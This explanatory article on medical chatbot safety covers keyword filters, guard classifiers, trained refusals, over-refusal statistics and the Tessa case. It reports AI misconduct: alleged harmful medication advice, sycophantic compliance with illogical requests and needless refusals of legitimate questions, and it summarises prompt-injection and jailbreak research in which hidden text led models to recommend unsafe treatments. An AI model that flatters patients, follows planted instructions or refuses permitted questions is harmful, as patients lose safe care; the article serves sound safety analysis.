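# Safety of medical chatbots: why keyword filters and fixed refusals fail against strategic inputs

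## Medical chatbots, their users and the harms to be prevented

A medical chatbot is a conversational program that answers health questions, whether its developer built it for medicine or for general use. A bad answer can injure someone, so developers add safeguards that block, change or add to answers to prevent harm. Many safeguards are static, meaning the rule stays the same whatever the user does and whatever the developer has learned since writing it. Examples include a list of forbidden words and a rule never to discuss doses. Static rules are easy to implement and inspect, but they let through dangerous requests that are worded in unfamiliar ways and reject harmless ones whose wording looks suspicious. How much either failure matters depends on who is asking and what could go wrong.

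### From scripts to language models

The oldest medical chatbots are scripted. Their developers write every answer in advance, and the program picks one by matching the user's message against a menu, a decision tree or a set of word patterns. Tessa, a support chatbot for people with eating disorders, started out this way. A purely scripted program can only produce sentences that someone wrote for it, but it cannot usefully answer questions outside the script.

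A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes each answer anew by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. It can respond to almost any question, but usually no clinician has checked the answer before the patient sees it. Some designs combine an LLM with fixed content. *Project Hermes* (2026) proposes a system for following up signals from wearable devices in which the medical content stays in a fixed store of question templates and the LLM only rephrases them. If a rephrased question has lost one of the template's key symptom terms, the system sends the template itself. This works when the system asks the questions, but most people who open a chatbot have questions of their own.

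People can take health questions to several kinds of chatbot. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok answer them along with questions on other subjects. Consumer health products also connect to the user's medical records, lab results and wearables. OpenAI announced one in January 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Microsoft now offers a preview of another, and its *Copilot Health* states that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent diseases". TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) describes rivals from Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon's assistant connects patients to clinical care when they report urgent symptoms.

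Health systems deploy clinic-run assistants in their own patient portals and can monitor them. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut introduced PatientGPT in March 2026. According to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), it explains lab results from the patient's own record, flags possible drug interactions and refers patients to virtual or in-person care. It was still a pilot in May, after nearly 400 conversations. Sutter Health in California and Reid Health in Indiana use Emmie, a chatbot from the records company Epic.

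Users do not keep to these boundaries. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that early testers of its dedicated health space had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, for instance while planning a meal. A safeguard attached only to the health space would have missed most of these conversations. OpenAI has since let users draw on their connected records in any conversation.

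### How many people ask

Press reports disagree about the volume of health questions, partly because OpenAI counts people and Microsoft counts questions. In January 2026, OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, and that one in four of its 800 million weekly users do so. By July the weekly figure was above 300 million. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, in *Health Check*, report over 50 million questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, which include Copilot and the search engine Bing. An older Microsoft page, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, gives the same number for daily "sessions".

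Some of the confusion comes from reporting errors. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reported OpenAI's figure of 40 million people as 40 million questions. TechTarget reported nearly 2 million health messages a week, but that figure covers only messages about health insurance. OpenAI puts the total for all health messages in the billions. These figures are the companies' own counts.

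Survey estimates of chatbot use also vary with the question asked. The American Hospital Association cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, in which about 32% of US adults said they turn to chatbots for health information or advice. OpenAI's own survey asked a broader question and found that three in five had used AI tools for their health or healthcare within three months. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June for the Pew Research Center. People's reasons included making their own diagnoses and understanding lab results, and nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. This finding measures satisfaction, and patients may also be satisfied with a confident answer that is wrong.

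### The path of a message

A patient might ask a medical chatbot an ordinary question such as "I forgot my blood pressure tablet yesterday, can I take two today?" In a fully equipped system, the question passes through four points before the patient gets a reply, and each point can have a safeguard.

The input check comes first, before the LLM receives anything. *ECHO* (2026), a design for a health assistant that runs on local hardware, has an input check in two stages. The first is a keyword filter, a static safeguard that acts when a message contains listed words or patterns. In under a millisecond, it checks for attempts to override the assistant's role, explicit signs of a crisis and topics unrelated to health. If it finds a match, the system returns a brief refusal or, in a crisis, the patient's emergency contacts, without calling the LLM. The tablet question would presumably match nothing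 and move on to the second stage, a guard classifier, which is a trained model that judges whether a message is unsafe. ECHO's classifier also sorts messages into nine intents, which range from benign to self-harm risk. It is meant to catch dangerous questions that contain no explicitly harmful language.

The standing instructions, or system prompt, are text that the operator writes once and the software places before every conversation. The system prompt in Project Hermes includes the line "NEVER make medical claims or diagnoses". No mechanism enforces this rule. The LLM receives it as text, alongside the user's text, and may or may not follow it.

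The LLM then generates an answer. Any refusal behavior it learned in training takes effect at this step, inside the model, so the chatbot's operator cannot turn it on or off separately.

The output check comes last and examines the drafted answer before the patient sees it. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system that gives each draft one score for clinical risk and another for invented content. The system releases the draft only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise revises or blocks it.

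A check on the user's input cannot detect a mistake that the model has yet to make. It can also make a good system worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, tested guard classifiers as input filters and found that they sometimes lowered the quality of refusals, because the filter returned a stock refusal before the LLM could produce one fitted to the question. An output check avoids both problems, but it requires waiting for the model's draft and then examining it.

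### Four harms

ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organization, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* notes that general chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for healthcare, though patients and clinicians both rely on them. However, ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out products designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI also ranks hazards by urgency, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a hazard hurts people often. "Misuse" also covers several problems that call for different safeguards.

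One harm to prevent is giving dangerous information to someone who means to hurt themselves or another person. The information is often ordinary. A pharmacist needs to know at what amount a drug becomes toxic, and so does a parent who has found an open medicine bottle. Their questions differ from a dangerous one only in purpose, which the wording may not reveal.

A chatbot gives a personal directive when it tells a particular patient what to take or stop taking, without an examination. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI over her death in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule that reduced her seizure medicine to zero in about 25 days, without a physician's approval. OpenAI has not yet answered in court,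 the allegations are unproven, and the company has withdrawn the model she used. Less drastic advice can also cause harm. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) cites a published case in which a patient followed dietary advice from ChatGPT, developed bromide poisoning and needed inpatient psychiatric care. The advice was defensible in context, but it didn't include a warning about when not to follow it.

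When a chatbot misses an emergency or crisis, the harm comes from what its answer leaves out. Science News reports on two volunteers in a University of Oxford study who gave the same model the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One called the headache the worst ever and was correctly told to seek immediate help. The other called it terrible, and the model said it might be a migraine and suggested rest in a dark room. A refusal would have been no better, because the patient needed to be told that this was urgent.

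A chatbot can also give dangerous information and miss a crisis in the same conversation. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege ChatGPT answered his questions about methods and at times deterred him from seeking help. OpenAI responded that safeguards such as helpline referrals "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones.

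A chatbot can make false medical claims in response to a question that there is no reason to block. When ECRI asked a chatbot whether a return electrode for electrosurgery could go over the patient's shoulder blade, the chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. A check for one harm may also miss another. *CareGuardAI* reports that when 200 answers were screened for clinical risk alone, 1% still rated 3 or more for clinical risk, but 42% did for invented content. Those ratings come from the system's own scorers, so they are better evidence that the two checks measure different things than of how many answers were false.

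Estimates of how often chatbots give unsafe answers depend heavily on the questions. In a 2026 physician-led study cited in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, four leading chatbots gave unsafe responses 5% to 13% of the time. The physicians were looking for failures, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots give unsafe answers in everyday use.

### Where the input comes from

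An ordinary patient asks a question without thinking about safeguards. Tolmachev and colleagues analyzed over half a million health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. In nearly one in five, people described their own symptoms, test results or conditions. Among conversations about symptoms and managing conditions, one in seven was on behalf of someone else, often a child, an aging parent or a partner. So a message about another person's medicines usually comes from a caregiver, even if a filter might flag it as suspicious.

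Chatbots also serve ordinary patients less well than they answer test questions. In the Oxford study, three LLMs working alone on written scenarios identified the condition with 95% accuracy and the right course of action more than 56% of the time. When volunteers described the same scenarios in conversation, the figures fell to under 35% and about 44%. People who used search engines and other ordinary means did better at identifying the condition, at just over 40%. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the researchers attributed most of the gap to the conversations, in which people gave details slowly and left some out.

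Some honest patients who get a refusal or a cautious answer find it unhelpful and ask again in other words or with more background. They mean no harm, but the answer they are pressing for may still harm them. In Wan's case, the Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, relaying The New York Times, reports that she raised worries about lowering her dose at least 158 times. Sometimes the chatbot told her to speak to a professional, but in many chats it did not. Within hours of drawing up new schedules, it had gone from advising her to see a doctor to praising her for no longer relying on a prescription.

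A malicious user may write exactly what a persistent patient writes, but wants the dangerous content to cause harm. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of threats in health systems, distinguishes two techniques. In direct prompt injection, the user's message contains text that the model treats as instructions overriding the operator's. In jailbreaking, the user frames or phrases the request to try to get around the safeguards.

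Finally, text from a third party can reach the model without the patient's knowledge. It may be in a retrieved document or a patient record, or malicious software may insert it into the patient's message. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 patient conversations with three small commercial models and planted hidden text in half of them. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 without hidden text. In a smaller trial in October 2025, three flagship models failed in 14 of 15 attempts. No real patients took part, and the setup assumes an attacker who can already interfere with messages between patient and model. Because the patient has done nothing wrong, a safeguard that tries to judge the user's intent assesses the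 wrong person. An input check that examines only the user's message will also miss text that arrives through documents. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, therefore tests injection through the user's message and through documents separately.

### Counting errors

A safeguard that blocks requests can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it blocks, which equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful.

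As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and that a filter blocks 90 of those and 5% of the others.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 blocked of 100 harmful | 90% |
| Miss rate | 10 let through of 100 harmful | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 4,995 blocked of 99,900 legitimate | 5% |
| Precision | 90 harmful of 5,085 blocked | 1.8% |

The filter stops nine harmful requests in ten, and yet more than 98% of the people it turns away had a legitimate question. The reason is the base rate, the share of harmful requests among all requests. Write p for that share, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

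precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated within one group, so they don't change with the mix of messages, but precision does. If half the messages were harmful, as they might be in a test set, the same filter would have a precision of about 95%. When harmful requests are rare, false alarms on even a small percentage of legitimate messages can outnumber the harmful messages the filter catches. To raise precision to one half, the false-alarm rate f has to fall to roughly p × r, which is about 0.09% in this example.

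That is hard, but one of the guard classifiers in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If recall stayed at 90%, precision in the example would rise to about 47%. That recall is a generous assumption for a classifier that the paper recommends only as an add-on. Volume also matters. If nearly all of the 50 million health questions that Microsoft receives each day are legitimate, a false-alarm rate of 5% would block about 2.5 million of them, and a rate of 0.1% would block about 50,000.

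Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system adds a helpline number to an otherwise complete answer, a wrongly flagged user loses a few seconds. In *ECHO*, a crisis match shows the emergency contacts but also stops the question from reaching the model, so a wrongly flagged patient gets no answer.

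## Keyword filters: what a word list can detect

A keyword filter needs no trained model, and most of the work lies in writing its list.

### The algorithm

The program first normalizes the message, which means putting it in a standard form. It converts capitals to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and may correct common misspellings, so "OVERDOSE!!" and "overdose" become the same string.

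Next, the program searches the normalized text for every entry on the list. Some entries are plain words or phrases, and others are patterns, usually written as regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) gives examples from a filter for an eating-disorder chatbot. One pattern matches "lose" or "cut" followed by "weight", and another matches any number of two to four digits followed by "calories". Patterns can also mark where a word begins and ends. Without those marks, an entry for "kill" would match "painkiller".

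Finally, the program can respond to a match by blocking the message and returning a stock refusal, attaching a warning to the answer, or redirecting the user to a crisis line or a member of staff. Each entry can have its own action. If nothing matches, the message goes to the model unchanged.

Let n(m) be the normalized form of message m, and let L be the word list. The filter flags m if at least one entry in L occurs in n(m), and otherwise lets it pass. Two messages that match the same entries therefore get the same result, regardless of who sent them or why.

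Suppose that a clinic's chatbot has a list with three entries. "Overdose" leads to a block, and "suicidal" leads to a crisis line. If "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" occur in the same message, the filter adds a warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Here is what happens to four invented messages:

| Message | Match | Action | What the sender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin? | Both drug names | Warning | The warning |
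| Can I take Advil with my Coumadin? | None | None | The same warning |
| My toddler may have had an accidental overdose of cough syrup. Who do I call? | "overdose" | Block | A poison center's number, at once |
| I've never felt suicidal on this antidepressant. Can I stay on it? | "suicidal" | Crisis line | An answer about the antidepressant |

The filter misses the question about Advil and Coumadin because these are brand names for ibuprofen and warfarin. A patient who wrote "my blood thinner" wouldn't get the warning either. The parent's question is a false alarm, and a serious one, because a refusal wastes time when a child may have swallowed something poisonous. The question about the antidepressant is also a false alarm, because the user mentions the listed word only to say that it doesn't apply.

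A keyword filter misses risky messages that use unlisted words and flags harmless messages that use listed ones, because it checks a message's words rather than its meaning. A longer list helps only up to a point. A developer can add every brand name of a drug, but nobody has a list of all the ways patients describe their medicines and moods. Broader entries would catch more of these descriptions but would also flag more harmless messages.

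Keyword matching produces many false positives even in clinicians' own notes. *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database* examined 500 mentions in patient records that matched a pattern for "suicidal ideation". Only 302 referred to ideation the patient had experienced, so the pattern alone had a precision of about 60%. A rule-based algorithm applied to the same mentions raised precision to 91.7% but missed 37 of the 302.

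### What happened to Tessa

Tessa, the scripted eating-disorder chatbot, made both kinds of error with real users. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed its conversations with 2,409 people from September 2019 to May 2020. Tessa delivered a prevention course on a platform from X2AI, later renamed Cass, in which certain keywords triggered a crisis module.

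One exercise asked users how they might respond to negative talk about bodies. A user replied that they would move on, since they were only hurting themselves with such conversations. The crisis module matched the words about hurting and asked about suicidal thoughts. The conversation then looped until the user gave up and did not return. In another exercise, Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, a user answered that they would not eat, and Tessa praised the answer. The team later replaced the praise with a neutral reply, which still did not address the answer.

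The 2023 failure had more to do with what Tessa could write. That March, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) told its helpline volunteers that it would wind down the helpline and make more use of Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes what happened when Sharon Maxwell tried the chatbot in May. Maxwell, a consultant in the field, had struggled for years with an eating disorder that began in childhood. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. It offered ideas that included resources for "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for more, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target, a daily calorie limit and a target calorie deficit. A focus on weight loss can fuel an eating disorder, though many people would find this advice unremarkable. According to The Daily Beast, some users reported getting such advice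 even after telling Tessa that they had an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

In 2022, Cass had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose replies that nobody had written in advance. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

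Until then, the script had been the safeguard against diet advice. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, said that by design Tessa "couldn't go off the rails". Once the software could write its own sentences, those sentences needed to be checked. Reddy and Reddy list the lack of a final check on answers among the failures. However, they still describe Tessa as a scripted chatbot, which contradicts Rauws's account.

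The script may not have been fully reliable either. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder nonprofit complained that Tessa had told her to swap "unhealthy" snacks for healthy ones. Rauws attributed that language to the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the research version used a proprietary algorithm to help choose its replies. They also warn against assuming that a chatbot will perform as it did in a trial after its software has changed.

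NEDA at first blamed an attack, citing "bad actors" in a comment to TheWrap and telling Cheddar News that someone had hacked the chatbot. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson cited a 600% surge in traffic and said that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were off-message, which would be about 25. Some visitors may well have been trying to trick the chatbot. But NPR had reported the helpline's closure on May 24, which probably also brought in curious visitors, and Maxwell's opening question was one any patient might ask. At least in her case, a missing safeguard explains the failure better than a strategic attack.

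A word list might have stopped the advice Maxwell received, but only if it was applied to the chatbot's answers. Her opening question matches none of the patterns that Reddy and Reddy print, so a filter on the user's input would have let it through. The answer, as she reported it, contained calorie figures, which the pattern for a number followed by "calories" would have matched.

### The middleware study

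Reddy and Reddy set out to show that a light software layer between user and model could have prevented the Tessa failure. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 100 test prompts for an eating-disorder chatbot and removed near-duplicates. Half of the prompts sought content that the chatbot's policy forbade, such as calorie targets, either directly or through euphemisms or indirect phrasing. Reddy and Reddy call these prompts malicious, although a patient with an eating disorder could send many of them sincerely. The other half asked about matters such as coping strategies and access to treatment. Google's Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, generated the answers.

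The comparison covered six configurations and two combinations. The table gives time and token use as multiples of the plain prompt's. Tokens are the pieces of text an LLM reads and writes, and their number largely determines what the model costs to run.

| Configuration | Malicious prompts blocked, of 50 | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, with no safety rules | 2 (4%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
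| Strict system prompt | 11 (22%) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter on the input | 26 (52%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LLM judge on the input | 50 (100%) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| LLM judge on the drafted answer | 50 (100%) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in a single call | 50 (100%) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Both judges | 50 (100%) | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Strict prompt, keyword filter and both judges | 50 (100%) | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The single-call version, which Reddy and Reddy favor, saves tokens by having the model write its answer and then a machine-readable verdict on whether the exchange is safe. The software holds the answer back until it has the verdict, and discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable. If the model detects a harmful request at the start, it skips the answer and returns only the verdict.

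The keyword filter stopped more than twice as many malicious prompts as the strict system prompt did, with no measurable increase in time or tokens, but it still let through 24 of 50. Reddy and Reddy found that the early safeguards did worst on indirect, euphemistic or disguised requests. The 52% figure applies only to this word list and these prompts, and it would have been higher on a test set with more plainly worded requests. The 26 prompts counted as stopped include any that the model itself declined, as it did twice with no safeguard, so the filter may have stopped slightly fewer on its own.

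The perfect scores need more caution. The input judge blocked 47 prompts according to the paper's text but 50 according to its table, and 50 prompts are too few to rule out a miss rate of a few percent. The same small model also wrote and judged the answers, so it could have made the same mistake in both steps.

A bigger problem is that the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Reddy and Reddy recorded how many of the 50 safe prompts each configuration flagged but did not publish the numbers, and they acknowledge that the test does not estimate precision on safe prompts. A chatbot that refused every message would also block 50 out of 50. The study is therefore decent evidence that a strict prompt or a word list leaves large gaps, but much weaker evidence that the judges would be usable in a clinic.

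The study also did not test a configuration that only scans the finished answer for forbidden words and numbers, which would have suited Maxwell's case. The full design includes that scan alongside other components.

### What 52% recall means in practice

Half of the prompts in the test set are malicious, a much higher share than in a clinic's daily traffic. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the keyword filter still has 52% recall. The study gives no false-alarm rate, so this example assumes 2%.

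- Harmful messages caught: 0.52 × 100 = 52
- Harmful messages missed: 100 − 52 = 48
- Legitimate messages blocked: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

The filter blocks 250 messages, but only 52 of them (21%) are harmful, and the rest are legitimate questions. Almost half of the harmful messages still reach the model. Keeping only the least ambiguous entries on the list could reduce the false alarms, but the shorter list would probably miss more harmful messages.

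These numbers suggest that a word list is a poor way to decide which questions to refuse. It seems more useful for sending matching messages to a nurse, who would have 250 messages to read instead of 10,000. The 48 missed messages would still need another safeguard.

### The case for word lists

A keyword filter is fast, adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, and always gives the same result for the same text until someone edits the list. Above all, it is easy to audit. A clinician who can't read code can still read a list of phrases, and when the filter blocks a patient by mistake, staff can find the entry responsible and change it. For example, when phrases such as "change the subject" kept interrupting the course, Tessa's original team turned off those triggers but kept the crisis module, accepting that it would sometimes activate by mistake.

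The best evidence for using a word list as a first filter comes from a telehealth company whose patients can message their clinicians. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, built a system to find messages from patients in crisis, for example because of suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. The system first selects messages using a broad list of crisis terms curated by experts. A statistical model then scores these messages, and crisis specialists read the ones it flags.

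In October 2022, the system processed 102,471 messages, of which about one in 180 was a real crisis. The word list selected 9,795 of them, so the model didn't have to process the other 90%. The list's false-alarm rate was 9%, and its precision was under 6%. The paper reports a recall of 99.3%, but one of its tables shows 28 crises among the messages the list did not select, which would make the recall 95%. Either way, the list missed few crises, and some of those it missed used expressions that weren't on it, such as "ER" and "not feeling okay".

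In the example of 10,000 messages, a list with these rates would catch at least 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 891 legitimate ones. That many false alarms would be intolerable if the list blocked messages. At the telehealth company, a false alarm only meant that the statistical model had to score one more message, and the model raised precision to 66%. The daily median time for specialists to see a crisis message was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before. Staff also continued to review the messages that the system had not flagged, so people whose messages it missed could still get help, but later.

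This list caught far more than the one in the middleware study, partly because it was broad and partly because many of these patients were seeking help and had no reason to hide it. Messages that users reword after a refusal are harder for a word list to catch.

A well-made list can outperform a language model. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, adapted existing lists of suicide-related terms to the way teenagers write. They tested the new list on 171,468 entries that 22 young people at high risk had typed on their phones. Human raters had judged 749 of these, or 0.44%, to be suicide-related. The new list and GPT-4o mini both found 86% of them, but 57% of the entries flagged by the list were suicide-related, compared with 36% of those flagged by the model. The older lists did worse than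 both. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a newer one might well do better.

The advantage also depended on the group. Among younger participants at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries were suicide-related, and the list's precision fell. Bloom and colleagues also had staff read all 8,247 entries the list flagged in one of the high-risk groups. About 53% were suicide-related. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and fewer than 15% expressed the writer's own current and seriously meant suicidal thoughts or acts.

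## Fixed refusal rules and refusals learned in training

A keyword filter is separate from the language model, and anyone can read its list. Refusals can also come from an operator's instruction, a stock reply, or the model's own training. Patients may see much the same sentence in each case, but the refusals fail for different reasons.

### Three kinds of refusal

A written rule is an instruction, such as "never give a dose", that the operator usually puts in the system prompt. Reddy and Reddy's tests showed that the model often doesn't follow it.

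A written rule can also leave many of patients' questions unanswered. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* compared six chatbots on the same 62 questions about cancer. Of the 372 replies, 116 (31%) gave no answer, typically on the grounds that the text supplied to the chatbot didn't contain the information. One chatbot answered only 36% of the questions, while another answered all of them. Even so, 72 replies contained invented or incorrect claims.

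A standing disclaimer is a fixed sentence, such as "please see a doctor", that the chatbot adds to an answer or gives in place of one. It blocks nothing when added to an answer, and if it replaces the answer, it is a refusal with a referral. In the cancer study, only 18 of the 116 non-answers included a referral.

A trained refusal is a tendency that a model learns when its developer trains it on human preferences, so it has no text that an operator could read or edit.

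Refusal counts depend on which responses are treated as refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, includes any response that doesn't engage with a request in the way the user would expect from the context, such as changing the subject. Most of the counts below are narrower and leave out vague answers that end in "see a doctor".

### How a model learns to refuse

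A language model fresh from its first training continues text, and refusing is not yet a settled habit. Developers usually add the habit in two steps. They train the model on example conversations, some of which end in a polite refusal. They then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same message and a person picks the better one under the developer's guidelines. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives answer A to message x a score r(x, A), and in the standard version

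probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by 2 points. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that it tends to write high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose that raters see many messages from people who want to misuse a drug, and that they nearly always prefer a refusal. The model can get high scores by refusing whenever a message mentions a drug and a large amount. It would then also refuse a parent who has found an open medicine bottle, but this would barely lower its score unless the raters also saw questions from such parents and preferred an answer. The procedure doesn't require the model's response to depend on who is asking or why. The likely result is a heuristic refusal, which follows a rule of thumb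 about topic or wording without an assessment of the case.

A trained refusal is also a static safeguard, because the model stays the same until the developer retrains it, but its results can still be unpredictable. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a test in which researchers asked Copilot and Gemini each patient question three times. Gemini sometimes refused to answer a question once, twice or all three times. A separate filter may have caused some of these refusals, but either way a patient could have received an answer by asking again.

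### Why safety training fails

The best-known account of these failures, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), names two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and be helpful, but also to be safe. Most messages don't bring these goals into conflict. When one does, the chatbot may answer instead of refusing, because safety training only makes refusal more likely, and the training to be helpful can have a stronger effect.

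The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers far fewer kinds of message. It may therefore understand a harmful request that its safety training never covered, and answer it instead of refusing. Such gaps seem likely in medicine, where a dangerous question can read like a routine question from hospital staff.

Results from 2026 partly support this. The benchmark in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* contains 1,100 high-risk queries with plausible clinical, educational or technical settings. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of them, GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8% and Grok 4.3 to 8.7%. These low rates show that current safety training covers a good deal of medicine. But GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.3, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer. Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers, so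 small differences between the rates may not mean much.

Results from the same benchmark also suggest a cause outside the 2023 account: later training can undo learned refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, while Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical version, did so for 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model reached only 4.8%, so medical specialization doesn't always have this effect. Still, a clinic that chooses a specialist model for its medical knowledge can't assume that it has kept the general model's refusals.

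Competing objectives also cause problems when the user wants nothing dangerous. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the user, partly as a by-product of training for helpfulness. A model that assumes the user is right will often seem helpful, even when the user is wrong.

### Models that comply with illogical requests

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with drug names. Many medicines have a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, so a claim that one is safer than the other makes no sense. The team had already shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so if a model went along with the claim, lack of knowledge was an unlikely explanation.

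Chen and colleagues chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, and tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They asked each model to write a persuasive letter that reported new side effects for a drug under one of its names and told people to take it under its other name instead. A sound reply would decline and explain that both names refer to the same drug.

The three GPT models wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama3-8B wrote it for 47, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant, refused only 21 times.

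The team then tried three changes to the prompt. They told the model that it could reject the request, told it to recall the facts about the drugs first, or did both. The table shows the number of rejections out of 50.

| Model | Original prompt | Permission and recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 | 46 |

Permission alone raised GPT-4o to 31 rejections and GPT-4 to 32, but made little difference to the Llama models. With both hints, Llama3-8B mostly declined without giving the correct reason, doing so 33 times. A patient who gets such a refusal still doesn't know that the two names mean the same drug. Chen and colleagues also note that the recall hint doesn't scale, because the person writing the prompt has to know in advance which fact will expose the error.

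Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, worked better. The team trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 illogical requests paired with good rejections, which larger models had written with the help of both hints. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training set, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100, and 79 gave the correct reason. Llama3-8B's rose from 30 to 99, and 70 gave the correct reason. The models also improved on requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so they had learned more than a list of drugs.

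The fine-tuned models may also have learned to refuse too much. The team gave them 20 requests that deserved a straightforward answer, ten of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not lead to over-rejection, noting that the models always explained their refusals, but this is hard to reconcile with refusal rates of 25% and 40%. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate (5 refusals in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%), but the results don't support the claim that there was no over-rejection. Scores on ten general and biomedical benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the refusals.

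The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones that reason before answering may do better. But training a model on examples of good refusals can still make it refuse when it shouldn't, unless the training set also includes similar requests that it should answer.

### Over-refusal in health questions

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate question because it resembles a harmful one. It accounts for part of the false-alarm rate.

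*OR-Bench* (2024) was the first large benchmark for over-refusal, with 80,000 prompts that models might wrongly refuse and 600 toxic ones as a check. According to the review of this work in *BioTIER* (2026), there was a strong correlation across the 32 models in OR-Bench between blocking toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. That suggested an unavoidable trade-off, but *BioTIER* also cites a later project, FalseReject, in which training models to reason about context reduced over-refusal without making them less safe.

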